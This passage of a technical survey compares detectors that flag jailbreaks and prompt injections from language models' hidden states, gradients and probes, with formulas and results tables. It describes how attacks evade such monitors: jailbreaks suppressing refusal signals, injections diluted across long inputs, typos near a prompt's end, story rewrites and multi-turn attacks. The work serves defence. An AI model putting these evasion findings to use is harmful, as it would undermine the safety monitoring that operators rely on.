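Oddly, MTK flagged fewer dangerous-sounding prompts than ordinary ones, probably because a quarter of its harmless anchors come from OR-Bench. When Zhang and colleagues gave the other detectors OR-Bench examples too, HiddenDetect's false alarm rate fell to 4%, but its detection rate also fell, to 80%, so the extra data doesn't explain all of MTK's advantage.

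Some of the anchors and test prompts come from the same datasets, although the paper describes their sources as different. OR-Bench supplies harmless prompts to both, and AdvBench supplies both malicious anchors and the requests behind the attacks. The AdvBench overlap probably matters little, because the method reached an AUROC of 0.93 on Llama-2 with a set of malicious anchors that excluded AdvBench.

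The choice of anomaly detector matters more. Averaged over three attacks on Llama-2, the AUROC was 0.94 with the isolation forest, 0.88 with a one-class support vector machine (which draws a boundary around the harmless examples), and 0.81 with a method based on principal components. Cutting the anchors to 200 of each kind lowered the AUROC to 0.84.

MTK takes little compute to run. In a model with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, comparing a prompt with every anchor takes about 210 million multiplications, and storing the anchors takes about 420 megabytes at two bytes per number.

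Although MTK uses malicious anchors, its forest learns only from harmless lists, so it can flag departures in any direction, not just towards harm. Tehabsim and colleagues found that on three of four models, SAA prompts had *fewer* malicious anchors ahead of their nearest harmless neighbours than harmless prompts did. By rank alone, these attacks looked more harmless than ordinary requests, so MTK could only catch them for being unusual.

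### Similarity to refusal

Before a safety-trained model writes anything, its hidden states often show signs that it will refuse. *HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measures these signs in models that accept both images and text.

They collect words that the model uses when it refuses, such as "sorry", "unfortunately" and "illegal", and build a vector $r$ with a 1 for each of these words and a 0 for the rest of the vocabulary. The logit lens turns the hidden state at layer $\ell$ into a vector of logits $z_\ell$. The score for that layer is the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

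$$F_\ell = \frac{z_\ell \cdot r}{\lVert z_\ell \rVert \, \lVert r \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For a vocabulary with only four tokens, "sorry", "illegal", "cake" and "the", $r$ is (1, 1, 0, 0). Logits of 3, 1, 1 and 1 give a similarity of 0.82. If the 3 belongs to "cake" instead of "sorry", the similarity is 0.41.

The method doesn't train a classifier. Jiang and colleagues use six harmful and six harmless prompts to choose the layers, keeping the range where the gap between the two groups is larger than at the last layer. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, this range is layers 16 to 29. The score is the area under the curve of similarities across these layers. When they summed the similarities instead, the AUROC on one set of image attacks was 0.83 with these layers and 0.64 with every layer.

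Applying the logit lens to 14 layers takes about 1.8 billion multiplications for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, fewer than the model needs to process one token of text.

The table gives their AUROCs. XSTest contains 200 unsafe and 250 safe text prompts, and FigTxt pairs text jailbreaks with 300 harmless questions. The harmless examples for the two image sets come from MM-Vet, a test of ordinary skills such as recognising objects and reading text in pictures.

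| Model | XSTest (text) | FigTxt (text) | MM-SafetyBench (images) | FigImg (images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.868 | 0.976 | 0.997 | 0.846 |
| CogVLM | 0.834 | 0.962 | 0.991 | 0.823 |
| Qwen-VL | 0.762 | 0.866 | 0.910 | 0.764 |

The near-perfect results on MM-SafetyBench come from tests in which the harmless questions differ from the attacks in subject as well as intent. XSTest is a harder test because its safe prompts include questions such as what crimes Harry Potter has committed.

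Jailbreaks are designed to prevent refusals, which is a more basic problem for detectors that look for a refusal signal. Jiang and colleagues themselves found that jailbreaks weakened this signal and delayed it to later layers. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, HiddenDetect had an AUROC of 0.09 against SAA on Llama-3, meaning that an attack looked less like a refusal than a harmless prompt did about 91% of the time.

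### Similarity to harmful requests

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) suggest a way around this problem. They compared hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the end of the full prompt, after the formatting tokens that the chat software adds. Harmful requests that the model accepted clustered with other harmful requests at the first position, but with accepted harmless requests at the second. The model therefore seems to represent harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse.

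Their detector, Latent Guard, uses the harmfulness signal. It needs labelled harmful and harmless instructions, from which it computes two average hidden states, $\mu_1$ for harmful and $\mu_0$ for harmless. The difference $v = \mu_1 - \mu_0$ is the harmfulness direction. A prompt counts as harmful if its hidden state $h$ falls in the harmful cluster. With ordinary straight-line distance, deciding which average is closer comes down to a single projection onto $v$:

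$$\lVert h-\mu_0 \rVert^2 - \lVert h-\mu_1 \rVert^2 = 2\, v \cdot \left(h - \frac{\mu_0+\mu_1}{2}\right)$$

The result is positive when $h$ is closer to the harmful average. It takes a few thousand multiplications, so the extra cost is negligible.

On Llama-2, Zhao and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions. To test whether the two directions also have different effects, they asked the model whether a harmless request could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers, and added one direction or the other to its hidden states. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

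A commenter on the online summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* pointed out that "No" is an answer to the question, whereas a real refusal would be to decline to answer it. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may only make the model produce words of refusal. This makes it less clear what the refusal direction represents, but it doesn't undermine the finding about the harmfulness direction's effect.

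Latent Guard performed about as well as Llama Guard 3, a guard model with 8 billion parameters, and sometimes better. The most striking result was on jailbreaks that use persuasion against the model Qwen2, where Zhao and colleagues report an accuracy of 75% for Latent Guard and 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. The harmfulness signal changed little when they retrained models to accept harmful requests.

This is the best evidence here that a sign of intent can remain detectable when the wording changes. But it holds only for some jailbreaks, and Latent Guard still missed a quarter of persuasion attacks. The harmfulness direction also varies between categories of risk, so a detector built on examples of fraud might do poorly on requests about weapons.

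### Similarity of gradients

*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) uses gradients instead of hidden states. A gradient measures how much a small change in each of the model's parameters would change the model's error on a piece of text. Developers normally use gradients to train a model, but *GradSafe* uses them to describe the prompt and leaves the parameters unchanged.

The method pairs the prompt $x$ with a compliant reply such as "Sure" and computes the error $L(x) = -\log p(\text{"Sure"} \mid x)$. If the model gives "Sure" a probability of 2%, the error is 3.9, and at 90% it is 0.1. Xie and colleagues found that unsafe prompts produce similar gradients on certain parameters, which they call safety-critical, and that safe prompts produce different ones. One way to write the score is

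$$s(x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \cos\big(g_i(x),\, \bar g_i\big)$$

Here $S$ is the set of safety-critical groups of parameters, $g_i(x)$ is the prompt's gradient for group $i$, and $\bar g_i$ is the average gradient for that group over some unsafe reference prompts. Cosine similarity compares the directions of the gradients and ignores their sizes.

The method assumes that the model would normally refuse. The gradient then shows how the model would have to change to comply, and those changes may be similar for a request about burglary and one about poison. If a jailbreak has already got the model to say "Sure", little needs to change, but the pattern of the remaining gradient may still be recognisable.

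GradSafe needs labelled safe and unsafe reference prompts but no training. It requires more computation than reading hidden states because computing a gradient usually takes about twice as much work as processing the prompt. It also has to keep intermediate results in memory, which model-serving software normally avoids.

Xie and colleagues report that GradSafe on Llama-2 detected unsafe prompts better than Llama Guard in ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot prompts, and in XSTest. GradSafe did this with no training, even though Llama Guard's developers had fine-tuned their model on a large dataset.

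### Linear probes

A linear probe learns how much weight to give each number in a hidden state. Logistic regression turns the weighted sum into a probability of harm:

$$p(h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

If the sum $w \cdot h + b$ is 2, the probability is 88%. If it is −1, the probability is 27%. Training chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise the error on labelled prompts, plus a penalty on large weights:

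$$-\sum_i \big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one. Latent Guard's projection has the same form, except that it takes its weights directly from the difference between the two averages.

Perfect accuracy on the training prompts is very weak evidence that a probe works. With 1,600 prompts and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, some set of weights will almost always separate the two groups exactly, even if the labels are random. The penalty reduces this overfitting, but a probe can still learn formatting or trigger words instead of intent.

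Tehabsim and colleagues trained such a probe on MTK's 1,600 anchors and chose its layer by cross-validation. The training prompts included no jailbreaks. The table shows the mean AUROC over their twelve attack families and, where available, the mean over ten attacks that Zhang and colleagues reported. The two sets of attacks largely overlap.

| Model | MTK (Zhang / Tehabsim) | GradSafe (Zhang / Tehabsim) | HiddenDetect (Zhang / Tehabsim) | Linear probe (Tehabsim) |
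|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.94 / 0.94 | 0.81 / 0.94 | 0.78 / 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.63 / 0.95 | 0.58 / 0.59 | 0.94 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.95 / 0.94 | 0.47 / 0.79 | 0.79 / 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.92 / 0.91 | 0.38 / 0.81 | 0.90 / 0.93 | 0.89 |

The probe ranked prompts nearly as well as MTK, and slightly better on Llama-2, with a much simpler calculation. MTK's more elaborate design seems to matter mainly on Mistral. (At strict thresholds, all four detectors caught far fewer attacks than these numbers suggest.)

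Reported results for GradSafe differ widely. Tehabsim and colleagues had to adapt it for every model except Llama-2. Even on Llama-2, with the official settings, they got 0.94, while Zhang and colleagues got 0.81. This gap is a reason for some scepticism about the results researchers report for a rival's method.

Larger classifiers can learn more complicated boundaries. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) trains small neural networks with 12.6 million parameters on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. On three safety datasets, their F1 scores were 99% (WildJailbreak), 83% (BeaverTails) and 84% (AEGIS 2.0). These scores were competitive with those of guard models over a thousand times larger, though the comparison assumes that Llama is already running. Existing guard models rely only on the last layer, so *LLM Safety From Within*, by Jiao, Liu and colleagues, uses linear probes to find relevant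 neurons in many layers and then combines them.

### Compressing the hidden states first

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, shrink the hidden states before classifying them. For each layer, they stack the hidden states into an array with one dimension for prompts, one for token positions and one for the numbers in each hidden state. They then approximate each entry by a sum of 20 products:

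$$x_{ntj} \approx \sum_{r=1}^{20} a_{nr}\, b_{tr}\, c_{jr}$$

All prompts share the patterns $b$ and $c$, and $a_{nr}$ measures how strongly pattern $r$ appears in prompt $n$. At each layer, this reduces a 100-token prompt with 4,096 numbers per token from 409,600 numbers to 20. A small classifier trained on labelled jailbreaks and harmless prompts takes these 20 numbers as input.

Kadali and Papalexakis describe F1 as consistently high across eight models, with the two groups already separable in early layers. Three of the models had no instruction or safety training and one had been deliberately altered to stop refusing, so the signal can't depend on the model preparing to refuse. It might come from the style of the jailbreaks, which mostly use role-play and direct orders to ignore safety rules. Kadali and Papalexakis didn't test optimised attacks such as GCG.

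Their best-known result, 78%, measures how often an intervention prevented a harmful answer, not how often jailbreaks were detected. In a separate experiment on the model without refusals, they skipped layers that had a high jailbreak score. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and left 94 of 100 harmless prompts with a normal answer. They counted garbled text as a successful defence.

### Training without jailbreak templates

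New jailbreaks appear constantly, and a classifier trained on old ones may overfit to their templates. In *Alert*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) train only on harmless and plainly harmful prompts, then test on harmful requests inside jailbreak templates.

Their detector, ALERT, reads a different part of the model. Inside each layer, the feed-forward step computes two vectors and multiplies them entry by entry:

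$$h = (W_c x) \odot \sigma(W_g x)$$

Lin and colleagues call $W_c x$ the context features and $\sigma(W_g x)$ the gating features. Multiplying them can hide a useful difference. If a context feature is 4 for harmful prompts and 1 for harmless ones, but the gate is close to 0 for both, the product is also close to 0 for both. ALERT therefore uses the two vectors before they are multiplied.

To find useful features, Lin and colleagues measured how far each feature's average on harmless prompts and on jailbreaks lies from its average on harmful prompts, in units of the harmful prompts' standard deviation. Suppose a feature has an average of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on harmful prompts, an average of 1.2 on harmless ones, and an average of 1.9 on jailbreaks. Harmless prompts are then 1.6 units away and jailbreaks only 0.2, so a classifier that learns this feature from plain harmful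 requests should also catch the jailbreaks. They found many such features in the context and gating vectors but none in the ordinary hidden states.

ALERT reads these vectors at the fourth layer, gives less weight to tokens that don't look like normal text, and averages the outputs of two small classifiers. It needs only part of one pass through the model. The tests combined three attack methods with three prompt sets, and about half the examples in each test were harmless.

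Average accuracy was 96% on Llama-3-8B, 90% on Vicuna-7B and 94% on Mistral-7B. The worst result was 68%, for AutoDAN attacks on XSTest with Vicuna. On Llama-3, switching to the context and gating features helped most, raising accuracy against AutoDAN on AdvBench from 49% to 94%. Weighting the tokens raised it to 98%.

Several of the competing detectors scored about 50% because they flagged almost nothing, which may be mainly a problem with their thresholds. GradSafe's average accuracy on Llama-3 was 59% in these tests, although Tehabsim and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.95 for it on the same model.

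Lin and colleagues call their setting "zero-shot", but they used jailbreaks to design ALERT. They chose the layer using AutoDAN prompts, and they compared harmful prompts with jailbreaks when deciding which features to read. AutoDAN is also one of the three test attacks, so the strong results on the other two are better evidence that ALERT works on unfamiliar jailbreaks.

HiddenDetect has been cited as support for reading early layers, but it uses layers 16 to 29 in LLaVA. Zhang and colleagues also found the later half of the model more useful than the earlier half for MTK. The best layer probably depends on how the detector reads the model.

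### Which scores detect harm

| Score | Examples needed | Main assumption | Responds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Harmless prompts | Attacks lie outside the normal range of hidden states | Unusualness |
| MTK | Harmless and harmful prompts | Attacks change neighbours abnormally from layer to layer | Unusualness, relative to both groups |
| HiddenDetect | Refusal words and a few prompts of each kind | Unsafe prompts set off signs of refusal | Coming refusal |
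| Latent Guard | Harmful and harmless prompts | Harmfulness has its own direction | Harm |
| GradSafe | Safe and unsafe prompts | Unsafe prompts have similar gradients | Similarity to unsafe requests |
| Linear probe, ALERT | Harmful and harmless prompts | Jailbreaks resemble plain harmful requests inside the model | Harm, or whatever else separates the labels |
| Tensor method | Jailbreaks and harmless prompts | Jailbreaks share patterns across tokens and features | Similarity to known jailbreaks |

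None of the harm detectors is built to catch an injection like the pancake recipe. An operator could instead train a probe on labelled injections, since logistic regression works with any two groups of examples.

HiddenDetect and GradSafe also depend on how the model learned to refuse. Both research groups found GradSafe weaker on Mistral and Vicuna than on the Llama models, which would make sense if those two had less safety training. This doesn't explain why HiddenDetect did best on Vicuna in both comparisons. Jiang and colleagues had chosen its layers on a version of LLaVA built from Vicuna, and Tehabsim and colleagues used the same layers for every model. Its poor results on other models may therefore be partly due to using layers that weren't chosen for them.

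## Which tokens to read and how to combine them

A prompt produces one hidden state per token, but a detector needs one score per prompt. Many detectors read only the last token, because its hidden state can depend on all the tokens before it. But the Latent Guard experiments showed that even a small change in which position is read can matter.

### Pooling rules and dilution

Suppose a linear probe gives each token $t$ in a prompt of $T$ tokens a score $z_t = w \cdot h_t + b$. A detector can use the last score, $z_T$, and ignore the rest. It can also pool the scores, for example by taking their mean, $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t z_t$, or their maximum, $\max_t z_t$. A weighted average lies between the two:

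$$s = \sum_t a_t z_t, \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{m_t}}{\sum_j e^{m_j}}$$

A softmax probe sets $m_t = z_t$, so high-scoring tokens count for more. An attention probe learns a separate vector $q$ and sets $m_t = q \cdot h_t$, so a token can be important without being suspicious. A rolling-window probe averages each run of $w$ neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average:

$$s = \max_t \; \frac{1}{w}\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} z_j$$

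The choice matters most in long prompts. Suppose someone hides the request for a pancake recipe in a long document, and a probe trained on injections gives each of the request's 20 tokens a score of 5 and every other token −2. Suppose also that the attention probe's $m_t$ is 6 higher on the injected tokens and that the rolling window covers 10 tokens. A document with no suspicious tokens would score −2 under every rule.

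| Rule | 20 injected tokens in 100 | 20 injected tokens in 100,000 | One stray high token in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.60 | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| Softmax | 4.97 | −0.74 | −1.92 |
| Attention | 4.93 | −1.48 | −1.97 |
| Rolling window | 5.00 | 5.00 | −1.30 |
| Maximum | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

In the long document, the injection raises the mean from −2 to −1.9986, a change that would be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between documents. Attention weighting also fails there, because the small weights on the other 99,980 tokens add up and leave the injected tokens with only 7% of the total weight, compared with 99% in the short prompt.

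Adding harmless tokens doesn't lower the maximum, but a single stray token can raise it as much as an injection does. If each harmless token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless prompt of 100 tokens has a 1% chance of a false alarm. At 100,000 tokens, a false alarm is almost certain. The rolling window avoids both problems in this example, but only because the injection is longer than the window.

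Dilution matters much less on text of ordinary length. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared these rules on Llama-3.3-70B, using probes that predict whether a conversation could lead to significant harm, not whether someone has manipulated it. On six outside datasets, attention, softmax and the mean did best and differed little, while the last token did consistently poorly. The maximum and the rolling window came close to the best rules on a set of medical dialogues, perhaps because a few words were enough to reveal the stakes.

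Attention weights can also be highest on the wrong words. In one example from McKenzie and colleagues, the word "jammer" got a high score, but "research" and "purposes" got most of the weight, so the probe classified the request as low-stakes. Placing a harmful request after a harmless one about a holiday itinerary could also lower the probe's score.

The best rule may also depend on the concept. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) looks for environmental, social and governance topics in text. Using the last token worked best for environmental topics, while taking the maximum across tokens worked best for social and governance topics.

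### Requests that the last token misses

Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, tested last-token probes on harmful requests wrapped in jailbreaks. The probes follow the design of SafeSwitch, in which a probe reads the last prompt token and activates a refusal component if it classifies the prompt as unsafe. If the probe misses a harmful prompt, the refusal component stays off and the model processes the prompt as usual.

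Each probe compresses the hidden state to 64 numbers before classifying it. The training data were plain harmful requests and harmless prompts, with no jailbreaks. Doda tested the probes on held-out harmful requests, both unmodified and inside jailbreak templates. The last row shows false alarms on XSTest's harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts.

| Result | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
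|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests caught | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Wrapped requests caught | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts flagged | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

The probes caught at least 96% of plain harmful requests from two other collections, so unfamiliar requests alone don't explain the drop. Lowering the threshold would catch more wrapped requests, but the false-alarm rates are already too high for most products.

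Increasing how many numbers the probe keeps from 64 to 1,024 raised detection of wrapped requests from 72.2% to 78.0% on Llama and from 86.9% to 87.6% on Mistral, but lowered it from 63.6% to 55.7% on OLMo3. The extra capacity probably helps little because the training data contain no jailbreaks from which to learn new directions.

Doda also measured how much of the difference between two groups of prompts the probe can use at all. The probe's first step responds to at most 64 directions in a hidden state of 4,096 numbers and ignores any change at right angles to all of them. If $\Pi$ projects a vector onto the directions that the probe responds to, the usable share of a difference $d$ is

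$$E(d) = \frac{\lVert \Pi d \rVert^2}{\lVert d \rVert^2}$$

This share was 9.0% to 12.6% for the average difference between plain harmful and harmless prompts, but only 2.4% to 3.5% for the difference between missed jailbreaks and harmless prompts. A random direction would average about 1.6% (64/4,096), so the probes barely detected what distinguished the missed jailbreaks from harmless prompts.

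A probe might still detect the harmful request earlier in the prompt. Doda could locate the original request in 87 of the 250 missed jailbreaks on Llama, 65 of 118 on Mistral and 127 of 328 on OLMo3. In all of these, the same probe scored above the threshold somewhere within the request and below it at the last token. On Llama, the average peak score within the request was 0.998, and the average score at the last token was 0.174.

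This is weaker evidence than it seems, because taking the maximum score over all tokens flagged every harmless XSTest prompt as well as every jailbreak, on all three models. On Llama, the maximum averaged 0.998 for the XSTest prompts, the same as for the harmful requests. Measuring harmless questions inside the same templates would have been a useful comparison.

The maximum probably failed so badly because the probe was trained only on last tokens, and its scores on other tokens may mean little. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found a milder version of this problem. Directions fitted at the last token always did worse when the researchers took the maximum over all tokens. They didn't test directions fitted on every position.

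### Following the whole sequence

Doda then tried a detector that uses the order of the hidden states. It first reduces each token's hidden state to 64 numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the training data vary most. It then fits two hidden Markov models, one to harmful training prompts and one to harmless ones. In each model, every token is in one of two unobserved states, each state produces points from its own normal distribution, and the chance of switching states depends only on the current state.

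The score measures which model explains the new sequence $x_{1:T}$ better, per token:

$$s = \frac{1}{T}\Big[\log p_{\text{harmful}}(x_{1:T}) - \log p_{\text{harmless}}(x_{1:T})\Big]$$

For example, if a 50-token prompt has a log probability of −4,000 under the harmful model and −4,100 under the harmless one, its score is 2. The training data contained no jailbreaks, and Doda set the threshold on the same data.

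| Model | Wrapped requests caught | Last-token misses recovered | XSTest prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.1% | 236 of 250 | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.0% | 106 of 118 | 15.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 97.0% | 310 of 328 | 6.0% |

Detection rose and false alarms fell on every model, a large improvement for such a simple method. But the jailbreaks all use templates and the XSTest prompts are plain questions, so the detector might partly be recognising the templates. Running it on harmless questions inside jailbreak templates would again test this. Doda found only a weak to moderate correlation between prompt length and score within each group, but this doesn't rule out that a difference in length between the groups affects the scores. Doda presents the method as a diagnostic tool rather than a detector to deploy.

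### Typos and fixed suffixes

Ordinary typing errors can also mislead a last-token probe. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) found that a typo rotated the hidden state at the mistyped token by 43° to 56° on average across three models. The effect fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens, so errors near the end of a message matter most.

The probes were trained on Llama-3.1-8B to detect malicious prompts, with the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate. An average of 3.3 character changes, mostly near the end of the prompt, cut the last-token probe's true positive rate from 97.4% to 85.4%. The rate fell just as much for a small neural network reading the same token. The table shows the drop, in percentage points, for other ways of choosing and combining tokens. MultiMax takes the highest score from each of several learned scoring rules and adds them up.

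| Reading rule | Errors near the end | A typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Mean of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Mean of all tokens, with a small network | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Attention over all tokens | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| MultiMax over all tokens | 0.5 | 3.9 |

Any kind of pooling solves the problem of errors near the end of a message. When errors occur throughout the message, a plain average includes all the damaged tokens, whereas attention and MultiMax can favour the intact ones.

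An operator who wants to keep a last-token probe can instead change where it reads. David and colleagues added a fixed suffix of about 30 tokens after the user's message, read the hidden state at the end of the suffix, and then discarded the suffix so it couldn't affect the answer. A probe retrained at this position had a TPR of 99.3% on clean prompts and 98.7% on prompts with errors near the end. The suffix added less than 4 milliseconds to a single request.

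The wording of the suffix also makes some difference. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) compared suffixes on attack datasets left out of training. Asking the model to classify the message as malicious or benign raised the AUROC by 3.8 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 3.2 on Gemma-4-12B, but only 0.6 on Qwen3.5-9B, where the AUROC was already high. Using an irrelevant fact about the ocean as the suffix made no difference to the AUROC on Llama.

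Asking for a classification into "A" or "B" without explaining the labels worked almost as well as naming the real categories, although naming them did help at a 1% false positive rate. Being asked to classify seems to matter more than the criterion. Suffixes also improved most of the pooled probes that David and Fomin tested, so an operator can use both.

### Gemini and prompts of a million tokens

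*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) contains the most thorough comparison of pooling rules. The team built probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google deployed. These requests are hard to identify because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers.

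The training mixture contained 1,928 short attack requests, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation. It contained no long prompts. For the long-context test, the researchers placed harmful requests before, after or between large collections of code. They built harmless long prompts, averaging over 900,000 tokens, in a similar way from ordinary coding requests. After they removed attacks whose request also appeared in the training data, 436 long attacks remained.

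The probes read a layer halfway through the model. Most of them first pass each token's hidden state through a small neural network, giving a vector $y_t$, and then use several heads, each with its own learned weights. MultiMax takes the highest score for each head and adds them up:

$$s = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_t \; v_h \cdot y_t$$

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments combines attention with a rolling window. For one head, it computes an attention-weighted average over each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest:

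$$s = \max_t \; \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j}$$

Because the weights are compared only within a window, 900,000 tokens of code elsewhere can't dilute them. The default version has ten heads.

They also used AlphaEvolve, a system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. After about 2,500 attempts, it found a more complex method related to MultiMax that uses both the highest and the lowest value of each feature. The search used some long-context data to score candidates, so the method's result on long prompts is a slightly less independent test.

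The table shows error rates at thresholds chosen on separate data to keep false alarms on ordinary traffic especially low. The harmless conversations are about cybersecurity, so they are harder to classify than ordinary traffic.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
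| Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
| Rolling window with attention (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| AlphaEvolve | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% | 32.1% | 6.6% |
| Moving average, then maximum | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 3.3% |
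| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% | 20.9% | 9.8% |
| Attention in training, MultiMax in use | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 2.7% | 70.5% |

The long-context results closely match the invented example. Averaging missed almost every attack, and attention missed most of them despite doing well on short prompts. Rules based on the highest single-token score caught nearly all the attacks, but some also flagged a large share of harmless code. The moving average gives the newest token half the weight, so it smooths out a stray high score much less than a ten-token window does.

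The 82% false-alarm rate may be partly due to chance. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. Some MultiMax probes' results varied widely between runs. The selected probe, the AlphaEvolve design and another version of the rolling-window probe didn't differ reliably in overall error.

Training on long prompts also worked, reducing the attention probe's misses from 88% to 1.3%, but it made training 22 times as expensive. At 4,096 numbers per token and two bytes per number, the hidden states for a single prompt of a million tokens would take up about 8 gigabytes, so the researchers had to keep moving data in and out of the processors' memory. The rolling-window probe achieved similar results after training only on short prompts.

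The test can't show how much of the failure came from dilution and how much from the input's length, which could also change the hidden states. *LongGuard* (2026) separates these effects for guard models by hiding short harmful passages in neutral text and varying the length and the harmful share.

The special designs may not be worth using for inputs of ordinary length. On standard classification tasks with another model, Gemma-2-9B, the plain attention probe did as well as the AlphaEvolve designs and slightly better than the MultiMax ones. This fits McKenzie and colleagues' results.

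### Attacks spread over a conversation

Multi-turn attacks remained a problem for every Gemini probe. These conversations begin innocently and become malicious over several turns, so no single short passage may be enough to reveal the intent. The selected probe missed 26% of them and flagged 11% of harmless conversations about cybersecurity. The two probes that missed the fewest attacks flagged over 70% of the harmless conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, when asked to classify the full conversations, missed 14% of the attacks and flagged 20% of the harmless conversations.

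The training mixture contains only 41 multi-turn attacks, which may be too few. The false-alarm figures are also rough. They are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that the test used 61 harmless conversations and the selected probe flagged seven.

The selected probe missed 2.4% of single-turn jailbreaks that used publicly known methods, while the averaging probe missed 70%. But when another Gemini model rewrote harmful requests as stories, the selected probe missed 42%. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21% when asked to classify the same prompts.

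### Deciding while the text arrives

All the Gemini tests score complete inputs. A streaming probe instead updates its score at each token, so it can stop an answer midway. This needn't take much compute, even with attention. As Kramár and colleagues point out, the probe can keep running totals of the weighted scores and the weights for each head, then divide the first total by the second.

A streaming probe can't wait for later text to explain a suspicious word, which is a particular problem in biology and chemistry, where harmless experts and people planning harm use the same terms. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, try to make the probe depend less on isolated words. Their method, SC-TopK, averages token scores over windows of 16 tokens. During training, it then averages the eight highest windows:

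$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}, \qquad s = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{t \in \text{top 8}} \bar z_t$$

A penalty also discourages large differences between the high-scoring windows of harmless conversations. The researchers don't apply it to harmful conversations because real evidence there may be scattered, and because applying it usually made detection worse. In use, the probe smooths its scores with a slow moving average.

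On biology tests with Llama-3.1-8B, SC-TopK's TPR at a 1% FPR was 35.55 percentage points higher than that of an earlier streaming probe.

He and colleagues mostly report a version of AUROC that covers only false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic scale. By this measure, the earlier probe scored 65% on the same tests. Switching to the eight highest windows raised this to 79%, and adding the penalty raised it to 82%.

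However, the eight windows needn't contain separate evidence. Each token typically belongs to 16 overlapping windows, so one extreme token could raise the scores of all eight. The benefit may come from spreading the learning signal over more tokens during training rather than from strictly requiring several pieces of evidence.

The rolling-window attention design from the Gemini study scored only 20% on biology conversations with Llama, compared with 68% for SC-TopK and 54% for a softmax probe. On another biology test the gap was small, 93% against 96%. A rule that works for requests buried in code may not work well for long technical discussions.

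He and colleagues also compared what the probe reads within each layer. Most probes use the hidden state, also called the residual stream. A probe can instead read the output of the attention step or the feed-forward step (MLP) before the model adds it to the hidden state.

On the chemistry tests, feed-forward outputs scored 12.0 points higher than the residual stream on Llama, 6.6 on Qwen3-8B and 10.9 on Gemma-2-9B. On the biology tests, attention outputs were best for Llama and Gemma, by 1.5 and 2.4 points over the residual stream, and feed-forward outputs were best for Qwen, by 3.6. The residual stream is the usual choice but was never the best in these tests, and an operator would have to test both attention and feed-forward outputs to find the better one.

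SC-TopK's advantage disappeared on McKenzie and colleagues' shorter and more varied conversations, where simpler probes that see the full text sometimes did slightly better. SC-TopK still makes mistakes on harmless text full of technical terms. In one example, most of the probes flagged a request for advice on a video game about spreading a virus.

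## Training data, and inputs unlike the training data

A probe learns whatever best separates its two groups of training examples. If all the attacks come from one source and all the harmless prompts from another, the best separator may be the difference in style between the sources, and the probe will still do very well on new prompts from those sources. Machine-learning researchers call this shortcut learning. It usually shows only under distribution shift, when the probe is used on inputs that differ from its training data.

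### How a shortcut outweighs the real signal

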